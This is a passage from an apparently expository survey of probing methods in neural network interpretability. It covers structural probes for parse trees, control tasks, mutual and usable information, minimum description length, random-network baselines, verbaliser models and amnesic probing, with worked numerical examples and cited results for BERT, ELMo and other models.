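Comparing averages across tasks can also mislead. Suppose BERT resolves any relation between neighbouring words at layer 2 and any relation between distant words at layer 8, whatever the task. If 80% of a task's examples involve neighbouring words and the rest involve distant words, its average will be layer 3.2. If only 20% of another task's examples involve neighbouring words, its average will be layer 6.8. The tasks would appear to occupy different stages even though BERT treats them alike. *Mediators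 in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* (2021) examines such intervening factors, and Niu, Lu and Penn returned to the question in 2022 with *Does BERT rediscover a classical NLP pipeline?*. It is safer to say that the tasks in these datasets became decodable in this order, on average, than that BERT runs through the stages one after another.

### Parse trees as distances

A parse tree is harder to probe for than a part of speech because it describes the structure of the whole sentence. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) turned the problem into one about distances, where the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them in the tree. In "The old guard opens doors", the links are The–guard, old–guard, guard–opens and opens–doors. "The" and "old" are adjacent in the sentence but two links apart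 in the tree.

The structural probe is a matrix B, which transforms the vectors of all words in the same way. Training adjusts B so that the squared distance between two transformed vectors comes as close as possible to the distance in the tree:

‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² ≈ d(i, j)

Here h_i and h_j are the vectors of words i and j, and d(i, j) is the number of links between them. Training minimises the absolute difference between the two sides, summed over all pairs of words and divided by the square of the sentence's length.

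For our sentence, a perfect result could look like this:

| Word | Vector after multiplication by B |
|---|---|
| opens | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| guard | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| doors | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| The | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| old | (1, 0, 0, 1) |

The vectors for "The" and "doors" differ by (1, −1, 1, 0), so their squared distance is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, which matches the three links on the path between the two words. The vectors for "The" and "old" differ by (0, 0, 1, −1), so their squared distance is 2, which matches the two links between those words.

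Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better than ordinary ones and left the reason open. Our example suggests a possible reason, because "guard" has three neighbours in the tree, each at distance 1 from it and distance 2 from the other two. With ordinary distances, any two of them would have to lie on exactly opposite sides of "guard", which is impossible for three points. With squared distances, each link can have its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, and the squared distances can then always match the distances in the tree.

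A real probe makes errors. Suppose it gives these squared distances:

| Pair | In the tree | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| guard–opens | 1 | 0.9 |
| The–old | 2 | 1.0 |
| opens–doors | 1 | 1.1 |
| old–guard | 1 | 1.2 |
| The–guard | 1 | 1.3 |
| guard–doors | 2 | 1.9 |
| old–opens | 2 | 2.1 |
| The–opens | 2 | 2.2 |
| old–doors | 3 | 2.7 |
| The–doors | 3 | 2.9 |

To recover a tree, we link the pair of words with the shortest distance, then the next shortest, and so on, skipping any link that would close a loop. This gives guard–opens, The–old, opens–doors and old–guard. Three of the four links are right, so the *undirected unlabelled attachment score* (UUAS) is 75%. But this tree joins every word to the next one, which requires no knowledge of syntax.

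On newspaper sentences, a baseline that joined neighbouring words scored 48.9%. The structural probe scored 79.8% on layer 7 of the 12-layer BERT and 82.5% on layer 15 of the 24-layer BERT. It scored 77.0% on ELMo, an older model built from LSTMs, and 59.8% on a version of ELMo with a random, untrained LSTM layer. A second probe predicts each word's depth in the tree from the length of the word's transformed vector. It found the top word in 90.1% of sentences at layer 16 of the larger BERT.

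Giving the transformed vectors more than 64 or 128 dimensions did not improve the results, although BERT's own vectors have 768 or 1,024. The syntax the probe finds therefore occupies a small part of the representation. Because the probe uses the same B for every sentence, these results are good evidence that the geometry of BERT's representations approximates parse trees, even though BERT was trained without them.

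The match is only approximate. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post accompanying the paper, gives examples in which several plural nouns separate a singular subject from its verb. The probe still put the subject and verb close together, but it also linked the word "the" to a verb, which no parser would do.

### What a failed probe shows

Low probe accuracy shows only that this kind of probe, trained in this way on these data, did not find the property at this layer. Early researchers sometimes took it as evidence that the property was absent. Belinkov quotes Adi and colleagues, who wrote that if one can't train a classifier to predict a property from a representation, the property is not encoded there, or at least not in a useful way.

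White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, asked whether the original structural probe misses syntax because it is linear. They kept the matrix B, so their probes had no more parameters than the original, but changed how the probe calculates distance. Their most successful version used a *radial basis function*, or RBF:

squared distance = 2 − 2 exp(−‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² / 2σ²)

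White and colleagues tested the probes on multilingual BERT in six languages. The RBF probe recovered more links than the linear probe in all six, scoring 62.8% against 58.0% in English and 57.0% against 48.5% in Tamil. Two other non-linear probes did less well. The polynomial probe was worse than the linear one in four languages, and the sigmoid probe was worse in all six. If they had tried only the sigmoid probe, they would have seen no advantage in using a non-linear probe.

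White and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic knowledge non-linearly, but their scores don't establish this. They suggest that the RBF probe works well because its formula resembles the one BERT uses for attention. For any given B, however, the RBF distance increases whenever the linear distance does. The recovered tree depends only on the order of the distances, so a linear probe with the same B would recover the same tree. So a linear transformation that gives the better trees exists, but training the original probe didn't find it.

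The likely reason is the training objective. With σ = 1, linear distances of 1, 2 and 3 become squared RBF distances of 0.79, 1.73 and 1.98. Words that are far apart all have distances near the maximum of 2, so training gains little by adjusting those distances and can concentrate on close neighbours, which determine the tree. White and colleagues make a similar point about distant words. The same effect would also explain why the RBF probe did worse than the linear one in three languages on a second measure, which compares the order of all distances in a sentence. A probe can therefore perform poorly because of its training objective, even when its form is adequate.

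White and colleagues probed BERT's final layer, whereas Hewitt and Manning got their best results from layers nearer the middle. This difference, along with the different model and corpus, may explain much of the gap between the linear probe's 58% in English here and the roughly 80% in the earlier study.

The definition of the labels can make an even bigger difference. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments by Nanda and colleagues on a small transformer trained on Othello moves. Linear probes for whether a disc is black or white had an accuracy of 62% to 75%. When the labels were "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99%. If a direction in the representation stands for "mine", a black disc lies at one end of it on black's turns and at the other end on white's, so a linear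 probe for colour can't rely on it. A researcher who tried only the black and white labels could have concluded that the model barely keeps track of the board, or that it does so non-linearly.

### Probes on newer models

Probing studies of 2025 and 2026 have moved from grammar to a wide range of other attributes, many of which Lee and colleagues list. Kim and colleagues (2025) found a linear representation of liberal and conservative perspectives in the middle layers of Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna models with 7 billion parameters. Nguyen and Leng (2025) found linear representations of truthfulness and honesty in Llama 2 models of up to 70 billion parameters. Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reported linear representations of attributes such as refusal and sycophancy in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 2. These open-weight models are large compared with BERT, but none is among today's most capable.

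Some attributes take more than one direction to represent. Engels and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle. A linear probe can still identify the day, because each point on a circle lies farther out in its own direction than all the others. But a linear probe trained to predict the day's number, from 1 for Monday to 7 for Sunday, would do badly, since Sunday and Monday are neighbours on the circle but at opposite ends of the scale.

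Frequency in the training data also seems to affect whether a model represents a relation linearly. Merullo and colleagues (2025) found linear representations in GPT-J and OLMo 7B for relations whose members often occur together, such as countries and their capitals, but not for rarer ones, such as companies and their chief executives. The models may represent the rarer relations in another form, or may not have learned many of the facts.

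An attribute like sycophancy is harder to define than a part of speech, and two studies can use the same name for different things. Lee and colleagues give gender as an example. One study tested whether a fixed shift turns "king" into "queen", and another looked at gender bias in sentences about nurses. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representation is well defined only if it specifies the model, layer, attribute and dataset.

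Syntax is also still hard to probe. Shen and colleagues cite work by Simon and colleagues (2025), among others, that used structural probes on carefully constructed sentences. The researchers found some syntactic knowledge in BERT but had difficulty separating it from meaning and from how close together words are in the sentence.

### Predicting the representation from the attributes

An ordinary probe can't show how much of a representation is devoted to an attribute. Shen and colleagues probed wav2vec2, a speech model, and identified the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. The two tasks have different numbers of labels, so the higher figure doesn't mean the model represents speakers more prominently than sounds.

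Shen and colleagues therefore reverse the procedure. Their *encoding probe* is a linear regression that takes the attributes of a word or a moment of speech and predicts the model's representation. They measure the unexplained variance, which is the share of the variation in the representation that the prediction misses:

unexplained variance = residual sum of squares / total sum of squares

They then leave out one group of attributes, train the probe again and see how much the unexplained variance rises. The increase is the variance that group explains beyond what all the others explain.

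In a simple example, a representation has two coordinates. The first is 10 for nouns and −10 for verbs, and the second is 1 in past-tense sentences and −1 in present-tense ones. Nouns and verbs are equally common, as are the two tenses, and part of speech is independent of tense. An ordinary probe predicts both attributes perfectly from the representation. The coordinates have variances of 100 and 1, so when the representation is predicted from the attributes instead, leaving out part of speech raises the unexplained share of the variance from 0 to 0.99, while leaving out tense raises it only to 0.01.

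In the standard version of wav2vec2, leaving out the speaker's identity raised the unexplained variance less than leaving out either the acoustic measurements or the speech sounds, even though the speaker was easy to decode. In a version that the researchers had trained further to recognise speakers, the probe explained almost none of the variance from about layer 7 upwards without the speaker's identity, while leaving out the speech sounds made hardly any difference. An ordinary probe could still identify the sounds in the top layers with above-baseline accuracy.

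Shen and colleagues compared lexical attributes, which describe the word itself, with syntactic ones in BERT. Leaving out the lexical attributes increased the unexplained variance more at every layer, but leaving out the syntactic ones also increased it. The pattern was similar in two other text models, RoBERTa and the more recent ModernBERT. Shen and colleagues conclude that the models encode syntactic information beyond what lexical attributes can explain.

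Differences in group size make the ranking less reliable. The lexical group has 100 numbers per word, far more than the syntactic group, and a larger group can explain more variation just because it is larger. In wav2vec2, the lexical group kept about 57% of its contribution when cut to 25 numbers and about 29% when cut to 10. Shen and colleagues therefore trust comparisons of the same attributes across models more than the ranking.

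The evidence for a separate syntactic contribution also has weaknesses. The lexical numbers are fastText vectors. A linear classifier predicted part of speech from them with only 62.8% accuracy, while Dalvi and colleagues reached 91.6% by assigning each word its most frequent label. The data differ, but the gap suggests that fastText vectors leave out much of the information in a word's identity, or at least that a linear probe can't recover it. The part-of-speech labels may have supplied some of this missing lexical information. The syntactic group also includes the word's position in the sentence, which BERT receives directly as input. Leaving out position alone would show how much of the "syntactic" contribution comes from word order.

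## Does a probe's accuracy tell us about the model or about the probe?

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it can learn things that the model never did. If a model gave every word an arbitrary vector, the same in every sentence, a probe with enough examples could memorise the label for each vector, such as "noun", and get most words right, even though nothing in the model groups nouns together. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that a strong enough probe can learn any task from a representation that loses no information about the input.

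### Probing for random labels

To find out how much a probe can learn by itself, Hewitt and Liang gave it labels that no language model could have learned. For parts of speech, they gave each distinct word one of 45 labels, drawn at random in the same proportions as in the real data, and used that label for every occurrence of the word. "Cabinet" might be labelled an adverb in every sentence. A probe can solve this control task only by memorising words, so it can do no better than chance on words that are missing from the training examples. Antverg and Belinkov later used the same kind of task.

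Grammatical links need a different kind of random label, because the right answer is another word in the same sentence. Each distinct word was randomly assigned to always link to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last word.

Hewitt and Liang trained their probes on the first LSTM layer of ELMo, using about 40,000 sentences. Besides linear probes, they used multilayer probes, which first pass the vector through a hidden layer (1,000 neurons by default). For links, the simplest probe was bilinear, meaning it scores a pair of words by combining their vectors through a single matrix.

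| Task and probe | Real labels | Control task | Probe selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Parts of speech, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Parts of speech, hidden layer of ten neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Links, bilinear | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Links, one hidden layer | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

For parts of speech, the default multilayer probe beats the linear one by 0.1 points on the real labels and by 21.6 points on the random ones, so its small advantage may come from being better able to memorise. Cutting the hidden layer to ten neurons removed much of that ability and barely reduced accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes, didn't help. For links, the multilayer probe's gain of 3.3 points is harder to dismiss, and Hewitt and Liang accept that some information about syntax may need a non-linear probe.

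Low probe selectivity shows that a probe *could* have memorised the words, but not that it did so on the real task, where a regularity in the representation may have been easier to learn. Hewitt and Liang compared the mistakes of the two probes. The multilayer probe often labelled singular names that end in "s", such as "Operations" in "Cara Operations Co.", as plural names, and the linear probe did so much less. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the multilayer probe combined two pieces of information, that a word is a name and that it looks plural, in a way that does not reflect what ELMo represents. This hypothesis covers only one kind of error, and the multilayer probe made slightly fewer errors overall.

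Accuracy on the control task depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that prompts the model and reached 74.5% on random part-of-speech labels. That would have made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests pointed the other way. The paper questions the assumption that, because the answers to a control task are random, a representation can't contain them. The random label depends only on the word, which a representation usually does contain. If one layer makes words easier to identify than another, the same probe will score higher there on the control task. In Hewitt and Liang's results, the linear probe scored 71.2% on ELMo's first layer and 65.2% on its second.

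Random labels for words are also the wrong control if the probe can use some other shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes on LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict whether copying a representation from the model's written-out reasoning into another run will recover the right answer. Representations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising the position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among representations at the same position. A probe trained on these labels can still learn that early positions do better, but it can't learn which representations succeed at a given position. Each of the 50 main probes beat its control, with an average gap in AUROC of 0.28 for LLaMA and 0.26 for Qwen.

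### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that a good probe should be bad at memorising. They argue that memorising words is part of knowing a language and that the random labels in control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, depending on the sentence, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the best possible "probe" for the task is a lookup table.

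They define the goal of probing as estimating *mutual information*, the amount by which a representation R reduces the uncertainty about a label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty without the representation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the representation. No probe's average loss, measured in bits, can be lower than H(T | R), which is why Lasri and colleagues' figures for BERT were lower bounds. The most accurate probe therefore gives the best estimate, however complex it is. Under this definition, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that contains the answer.

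Under this definition, BERT's representations of a sentence together contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence itself, provided that no two sentences produce the same representations. BERT computes them from the sentence alone, and by the *data-processing inequality*, no computation on an input can add information about an attribute. No information is lost either, because one could in principle work out the sentence from its representations. The argument doesn't depend on what BERT learned, so it would also apply to a network with random weights. Pimentel and colleagues accept that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, and not about the model.

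They still tested multilingual BERT in eleven languages, training 50 multilayer probes for each estimate and keeping the best. For comparison, they did the same with fastText vectors, which ignore context. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. BERT's representations reduced this to 0.23 bits and fastText's vectors to 0.39, so BERT's advantage was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the original uncertainty. BERT did better than fastText on this task in only five of the eleven languages. In Turkish, 0.36 bits remained with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. For the type of grammatical link between two words, BERT did better in every language, but by no more than 12%.

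The Turkish result can't be a correct measurement of mutual information. If BERT's vector for a word determines which word it is, it must contain at least as much information as the word's fastText vector. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the result to limited training data, which kept the probe from learning to extract everything from BERT. That seems a good explanation, but it means their estimates also depend on how easily a probe can learn from a representation, even though they chose probes to be as strong as possible.

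### Information that a limited probe can use

Pimentel and colleagues concede that BERT may make syntactic information easier to extract, and they recommend that future research define ease of extraction more rigorously. In a footnote, they cite *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) as one possible attempt.

Xu and colleagues begin with encrypted messages. In Shannon's information theory, an intercepted message contains a lot of information about the enemy's plans, since someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. For anyone else it is almost useless until someone supplies the key. To capture the difference, Xu and colleagues fix a class V of permitted predictors and define the *usable information* in R about T as

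I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

H_V(T) is the lowest average loss that a predictor in V can reach without the representation, and H_V(T | R) is the lowest it can reach with the representation. If V includes every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. If V includes only linear probes, usable information is the information that linear probes can extract.

Suppose a representation has two coordinates, each of which is 1 or −1 at random, and a noun is plural whenever the two are equal. The coordinates determine whether the noun is plural, so the mutual information between the representation and the noun's number is one bit. A linear probe turns a weighted sum of the coordinates into a probability, and here any nonzero weights increase its average loss. The information usable by linear probes is therefore zero. If the next layer multiplies the two coordinates together,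 the product is 1 for plurals and −1 for singulars, and a linear probe can extract the whole bit. The layer has created one bit of usable information without increasing the mutual information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a representation that encodes an attribute in a highly non-linear form can have a lot of total information but little usable information.

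This removes most of the disagreement. Pimentel and colleagues are right about total information, but measuring it can't distinguish a trained model from the text it reads. Researchers who compare layers or models are asking how much of the information a certain kind of probe could use, which can change from layer to layer. Their choice of a linear or multilayer probe therefore determines which question they are asking. A linear probe is a natural stand-in for a single neuron or attention head, which starts by taking weighted sums of the coordinates. Later layers together can compute much more than a linear probe can, so the probe can miss information they use.

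Measuring usable information still requires a baseline. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe predicted 71.2% of the random labels from ELMo's representations, so those labels count as partly usable too. Finding what the model adds means subtracting what the word alone provides. Pimentel and colleagues' comparison with fastText does this, and *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity* describes a version of usable information that measures only what goes beyond a second variable, such as the word.

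### Counting the cost of learning

The definition of usable information assumes the best predictor in the class, but training a probe on limited data may not find it. Two representations could have the same usable information even if a probe needs a hundred examples to learn to predict the labels from the first and a million from the second. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) includes this difference in the measurement by treating a probe as a way to compress labels.

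They imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who both have the representations. Only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label costs −log2 p bits, which is 1 bit at 50% and 0.15 bits at 90%. But Bob doesn't have a trained probe, so the cost of the probe has to count as well. The *online code* includes it indirectly:

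1. Alice and Bob agree on the type of probe, the seed, the training method and a division of the labels into blocks.
2. Alice sends the first block without a probe. With K possible labels, each one costs log2 K bits.
3. Both train the same probe on the first block.
4. Alice uses the probe's probabilities to encode the second block and sends it.
5. Both retrain the probe on everything sent so far, Alice sends the next block, and they continue until Bob has all the labels.

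Suppose there are 1,000 labels of four equally likely kinds. Without the representation, each label costs two bits, so all of them cost 2,000. With two different representations, the online code might go like this:

| Labels sent | Labels used to train the probe | Bits per label, representation A | Bits in block | Bits per label, representation B | Bits in block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 2.0 | 200 | 2.0 | 200 |
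| 101–200 | 100 | 1.3 | 130 | 1.9 | 190 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.6 | 120 | 1.6 | 320 |
| 401–1,000 | 400 | 0.25 | 150 | 0.9 | 540 |
| Total | | | 600 | | 1,250 |

With representation A, 600 bits are enough, so the *compression* is 2,000/600, or 3.3. With representation B, the compression is 1.6. A probe trained on all 1,000 labels may be equally accurate on both, so a researcher who looked only at final accuracy would miss the difference.

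Compression can be misleading when some labels are much more common than others. If one of the four kinds made up 85% of the labels and the others 5% each, Alice could give the common one a short code and send the labels at about 0.85 bits each, a compression of 2.4, without using the representation.

Voita and Titov applied the method to Hewitt and Liang's ELMo data, using a probe with two hidden layers. On the first LSTM layer, the probe's accuracy was 97.5% on real parts of speech and 91.9% on random labels. The online code needed 96 kilobits for the real labels and 515 for the random ones, more than five times as many. On the layer below, which doesn't use context, the probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), presumably because many words have more than one part of speech but only one random label. The real labels still had the shorter code,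 at 173 kilobits to 302. A second method, which explicitly includes the probe's weights in the code length, gave a similar pattern. Voita and Titov also report that changing the probe's size affected accuracy but left code lengths stable, so a researcher doesn't have to search for the right probe first.

Description length and probe selectivity can rank layers differently. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second LSTM layer than on the first (96.6% and 97.2%), but its probe selectivity was higher (31.4 and 26.0). They suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because words are easier to identify there, not because that layer represents parts of speech better. The online code for the real labels was shorter on the first layer (96 kilobits) than on the second (115 kilobits). Probe selectivity favours the second layer only because random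 labels are harder to learn from it. A layer can therefore have higher probe selectivity because words are harder to identify from it, even if parts of speech are no easier to read.

### Untrained networks as a baseline

Another way to separate the model from the probe is to keep the real labels and replace the model with an untrained one. Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's context-free word vectors through an LSTM with random weights. A linear probe on the output labelled 96.3% of parts of speech correctly, compared with 96.6% for ELMo's second layer. The gap was larger for grammatical links, where a bilinear probe scored 79.9% on the untrained network and 84.5% on ELMo. Zhang and Bowman had also found a small gap for parts of speech in 2018. According to Hewitt and Liang, the trained models did clearly better when Zhang and Bowman gave the probe fewer examples. This agrees with Voita and Titov's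 view that the amount of data a probe needs is informative.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), since revised, turns this comparison into a statistical test. The title refers to researchers who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner in 2009 and showed it pictures of people. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions, because it did not correct for the number of regions tested. The corresponding test for a probe is to run the same analysis on many copies of the network with random weights and calculate

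p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

The first experiment probed BERT for the sentiment of film reviews. For each layer, the researchers averaged the vectors in each of 1,000 sentences and trained a linear probe on the averages, then did the same for 100 copies of BERT with new random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but no layer's result was statistically significant when compared with the random copies, although the effect grew in the later layers. The random copies, like Heap and colleagues' random transformers, still give repeated words similar vectors, so a probe can learn which words go with praise.

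The result shows that better-than-chance accuracy on sentiment is very weak evidence that BERT has computed anything about it. It doesn't show that BERT lacks a representation of sentiment, because a linear probe with 768 coordinates and only about 900 training sentences at a time can easily overfit, which could hide a real difference.

When parts of speech were tested on 500 sentences, only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the random copies. The effects were much smaller than when the baseline was always guessing the most common label. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack part-of-speech information, since much of it is already available from the word vectors and remains after passing through random layers.

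In the third experiment, the researchers used pythia-160m, a small relative of pythia-1b, and trained linear probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time they kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. Probes on the word vectors alone had an R² (the share of the variation in the coordinates that a probe explains) of about 0.45, around 100 standard deviations above guessing. Probes applied after all the random layers still had an R² of about 0.38. Probes on the trained model's layers did slightly better than those on the random ones, and by the final layers the difference was about 25 standard deviations.

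The effect was as large as 25 standard deviations mainly because the random networks all scored about the same. The improvement in R² was modest. The trained layers therefore add some information about geography, but most of what a probe can decode is already in the word vectors. This control kept the trained word vectors, whereas the control for sentiment randomised them too. Randomising everything tests whether training taught the model geography, while keeping the word vectors tests only what the layers add.

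### When almost anything is linearly decodable

Random networks do so well partly because they give the probe many different features to combine. Suppose the input is a single number z, and a network with random weights computes many wavy functions of z, each with its own frequency and starting point. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of these functions. With three functions, the sum can take only a few shapes, but with thousands it can approximate almost any smooth function of z, including z itself. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) generalizes this argument, showing that under mild conditions the error of the best linear probe on random features approaches zero as the number of features grows.

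The theorem doesn't specify how many features are enough, so the researchers ran a simulation whose inputs were points in a square, each described by two coordinates. They gave each point to the networks as 256 fixed random waves and compared trained and untrained networks of various widths. At a width of about 100, a linear probe could recover both coordinates almost perfectly from an untrained network. At that width and above, the probe's accuracy didn't distinguish trained networks from untrained ones.

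Their reverse test works like Shen and colleagues' encoding probe, except that the score is the share of the representation's variance that the attributes do explain, so a score near 1 means they make up most of the representation. In the untrained networks, the score levelled off at about 0.2 because most of the variance lay in curved directions that the ordinary probe ignores. At a width of 1,024, a network trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, scored 0.78, and one trained with it scored 0.99. The penalty seems to help because reading an attribute from a direction with little variance requires large weights, so training moves the attribute to directions with more variance. An ordinary linear probe scored perfectly on both trained networks.

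A linearly decodable attribute may be only a small part of a representation. Kutluozen and colleagues say a network has a *linear world model* of some attributes only if they account for most of the variance in its representation. Few attributes of a text could meet that standard. The reverse score for a single attribute can't exceed the share of variance in the representation's largest direction. If that share is 10%, the maximum score is 0.10, so 0.08 is high. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the score by its maximum. A low score also doesn't show that the model doesn't use the attribute, since later layers can amplify a weak signal. An attribute that follows a curve, like the days of the week arranged in a circle, also scores lower than its importance would suggest.

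The pretrained models in the study are all vision models, including DINOv3 and CLIP. They had more structure than random features would produce but fell well short of a linear world model. How far these results apply to language models is unclear. The theorem isn't specific to images, but a sentence varies in many more ways than a point in a square, so a random network might need to be far wider before everything about the sentence became linearly decodable. The experiments on untrained LSTMs and BERT suggest that existing networks are wide enough to make attributes decodable when those attributes depend mostly on individual words.

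### When the probe is a language model

The strongest probes now in use are language models. A *verbaliser* receives representations from a target model, along with a question, and answers in words. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tests two methods to see whether such answers tell us anything about the target model that we couldn't get from its input. Patchscopes inserts the representation of one token into a verbaliser, which needs no further training if it is a copy of the target model. Latent Interpretation Tuning, or LIT, gives the verbaliser the representations of all the tokens and trains it to answer questions about them.

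Researchers had evaluated both methods with questions about facts, such as the currency of a country mentioned in the text. Li and colleagues added a baseline that received the text and the question but no representations. With Llama 3.1 8B as both target and verbaliser, LIT answered 64% of the questions correctly on average and Patchscopes 38%. The baseline, which was the same model without the extra training, also scored 64%. With Ministral 8B, LIT scored 61%, Patchscopes 27% and the baseline 68%.

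Some individual results differ from the averages. With Llama, LIT did significantly better than the baseline on which sport an athlete plays (84% to 76%) and significantly worse on which country a dish comes from (45% to 58%). When a verbaliser matches the baseline, we also can't tell from these questions whether it ignores what the target model has added to the text.

Li and colleagues then checked whether a verbaliser could recover enough of the text from the representations to answer from the text alone. They trained another copy of Llama on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its representations, then gave the reconstructions to an ordinary Llama with the questions. The ordinary Llama averaged 64% across the six kinds of question, the same as LIT. A verbaliser could therefore get its score by recovering the input and answering from its own knowledge, much as a part-of-speech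 probe can recognise a word and look up its label.

We can tell whether an answer comes from the target model or the verbaliser only if the two have learned different facts. Li and colleagues built a test of this kind and found that the verbalisers often relied on their own knowledge. They could answer with facts that they had learned and the target model had not.

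## Does the model use the information that has been found in it?

Researchers can measure a probe's accuracy without looking at the model's output, and Belinkov calls this disconnect a main limitation of probing. Belinkov also cites some evidence of a link from Lovering and colleagues (2021), who found that models' predictions tended to be more consistent with properties that were easier to extract from their representations. But researchers can't tell from this tendency whether a model uses a particular attribute.

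### Training data in which an attribute is useless

One way to test the link is to train a model on a task where an attribute can't help, then probe for the attribute anyway. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, did this for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They kept only the sentence pairs in the MultiNLI dataset whose main verbs were both in the past tense, about 70,000 of the roughly 393,000 training pairs. Because tense never varied, a model couldn't use it to tell an implication from a contradiction.

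They call the result a *control dataset*. Unlike a control task, which gives the probe random labels, a control dataset changes the model's own training data. Ravichander and colleagues made two more, one in which every subject was singular and another in which every object was singular. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of model on random MultiNLI samples of the same size.

The models were older sentence encoders. One adds up the vectors of a sentence's words, and three combine the outputs of an LSTM in different ways. For the LSTM that averages its outputs, the probes had these accuracies, where guessing would give 50%:

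| Attribute | Attribute varied in training | Attribute constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Holding an attribute constant never lowered the probe's accuracy by more than 2.6 points in any of the four encoders, and twice the accuracy was slightly higher. Memorised verbs or nouns can't explain this, because the probe's training and test sentences had different target words.

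Being able to decode information from a model doesn't show that the model uses it. If a probe for tense scores about 83% whether or not tense could help the model, we can't tell from the score whether tense could help the model we have.

Most of the information came from the word vectors. The encoders started from GloVe vectors, which other researchers had already trained on a different task. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead and trained on all of MultiNLI, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4% for the same LSTM. The control dataset still made little difference. With random vectors and the smaller training sets, the probe scored 63.8% when tense had varied and 63.1% when it had not.

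An automatic parser supplied the labels for the control datasets. Its tense labels matched the original probing labels only 89% of the time, so the datasets probably included some present-tense pairs. Ravichander and colleagues therefore also built an artificial task that they could control completely. Each sentence was a string of the letters "a" and "b", and one string "implied" another if both began with the same letter. They then inserted a "c" at a random place in half the strings. The "c" had nothing to do with the answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Smaller encoders retained less information about the "c", although they did the main task equally well.

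So a network with spare capacity may keep information even if its task doesn't require it. An untrained LSTM might also preserve some trace of the "c", so the experiment can't show that training put the information there. The encoders were much simpler than transformers, which might retain more or less information. But in any architecture, being able to decode information doesn't show that the network uses it.

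### Removing an attribute from the representation

If a model uses an attribute, removing it should make the model's predictions worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this idea into a procedure:

1. Collect the model's representations of many words and train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from them.
2. Remove the direction that the classifier reads. If w is its weight vector, scaled to length 1, each representation h becomes h − (w · h)w. The classifier's weighted sum is now zero for every word. With more than two labels, the classifier has a direction for each label, and all of them go.
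3. Train a new classifier on the altered representations and remove its directions too. Stop when a new classifier scores within one point of always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the altered representations to the rest of the model and measure how its predictions change.
5. Do the same after removing an equal number of random directions.

The first three steps are called *iterative nullspace projection*, or INLP. The repetition is necessary because one classifier rarely finds every direction from which the attribute can be predicted.

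Elazar and colleagues applied this to the last layer of the 12-layer BERT. In the experiment below, the input included the word BERT had to predict, and BERT predicted it correctly about 94% of the time before any information was removed.

| Attribute | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words correct, random directions removed | Words correct, attribute removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of grammatical link | 76.0% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
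| Part of speech, 45 labels | 89.5% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 labels | 92.3% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

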